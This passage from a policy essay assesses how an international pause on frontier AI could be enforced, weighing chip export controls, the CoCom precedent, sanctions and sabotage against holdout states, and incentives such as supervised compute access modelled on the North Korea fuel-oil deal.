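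Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a more direct case against relying on chips. It argues that smuggling and more efficient methods have already undermined the idea of a permanent choke point, and cites DeepSeek's success with limited hardware. The holdout arithmetic supports both points, and they are sound. The paper also argues that the benefits of AI depend increasingly on how widely a country uses it, not on who has the best model. That matters in an economic race but has little bearing on a pause, which covers only the most capable systems. Chatham House recommends adding limits on training, checks on cloud customers and controls on the use of advanced models. MIRI's draft already contains versions of the first two, so the disagreement is mainly about how long chip controls can work without other measures.

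Galeev and Sastry are more optimistic about the precedent, concluding that CoCom "for all intents and purposes" worked. The Soviet evidence gives them some support if CoCom's purpose was to help keep the West ahead. It is much less encouraging for a coalition that has to keep a country below a fixed level of capability, since the Soviet Union went on acquiring better computers throughout the embargo.

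### Penalties and rewards

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea is a poor example, since it built about 60 warheads despite sanctions. MIRI's better argument is that sabotage repeatedly set back Iran's programme. A coalition could disable a data centre more easily than a buried enrichment plant, because a data centre needs a lot of power and is hard to hide. But a small, dispersed cluster would not be such an easy target, and any government would hesitate to seize hardware from a country with nuclear weapons.

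The threat of penalties would probably work best on countries that had not yet started an AI programme. Nicholas Miller found that fear of American sanctions kept states that depended on the United States from starting nuclear programmes, and most countries depend on the United States or China for both trade and AI. The countries that the threat did not deter would be the determined ones, as they were with nuclear weapons.

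For those countries, the most relevant precedent may be the offer of fuel oil and reactors that froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. Under MIRI's draft, countries that joined would similarly get supervised use of the coalition's computers for approved work, and poorer ones would get help paying for inspections. But North Korea kept its fuel rods and worked on enrichment while the agreement lasted, so a coalition that offered computing time would want a new member's own chips under inspection before it delivered much of that time.
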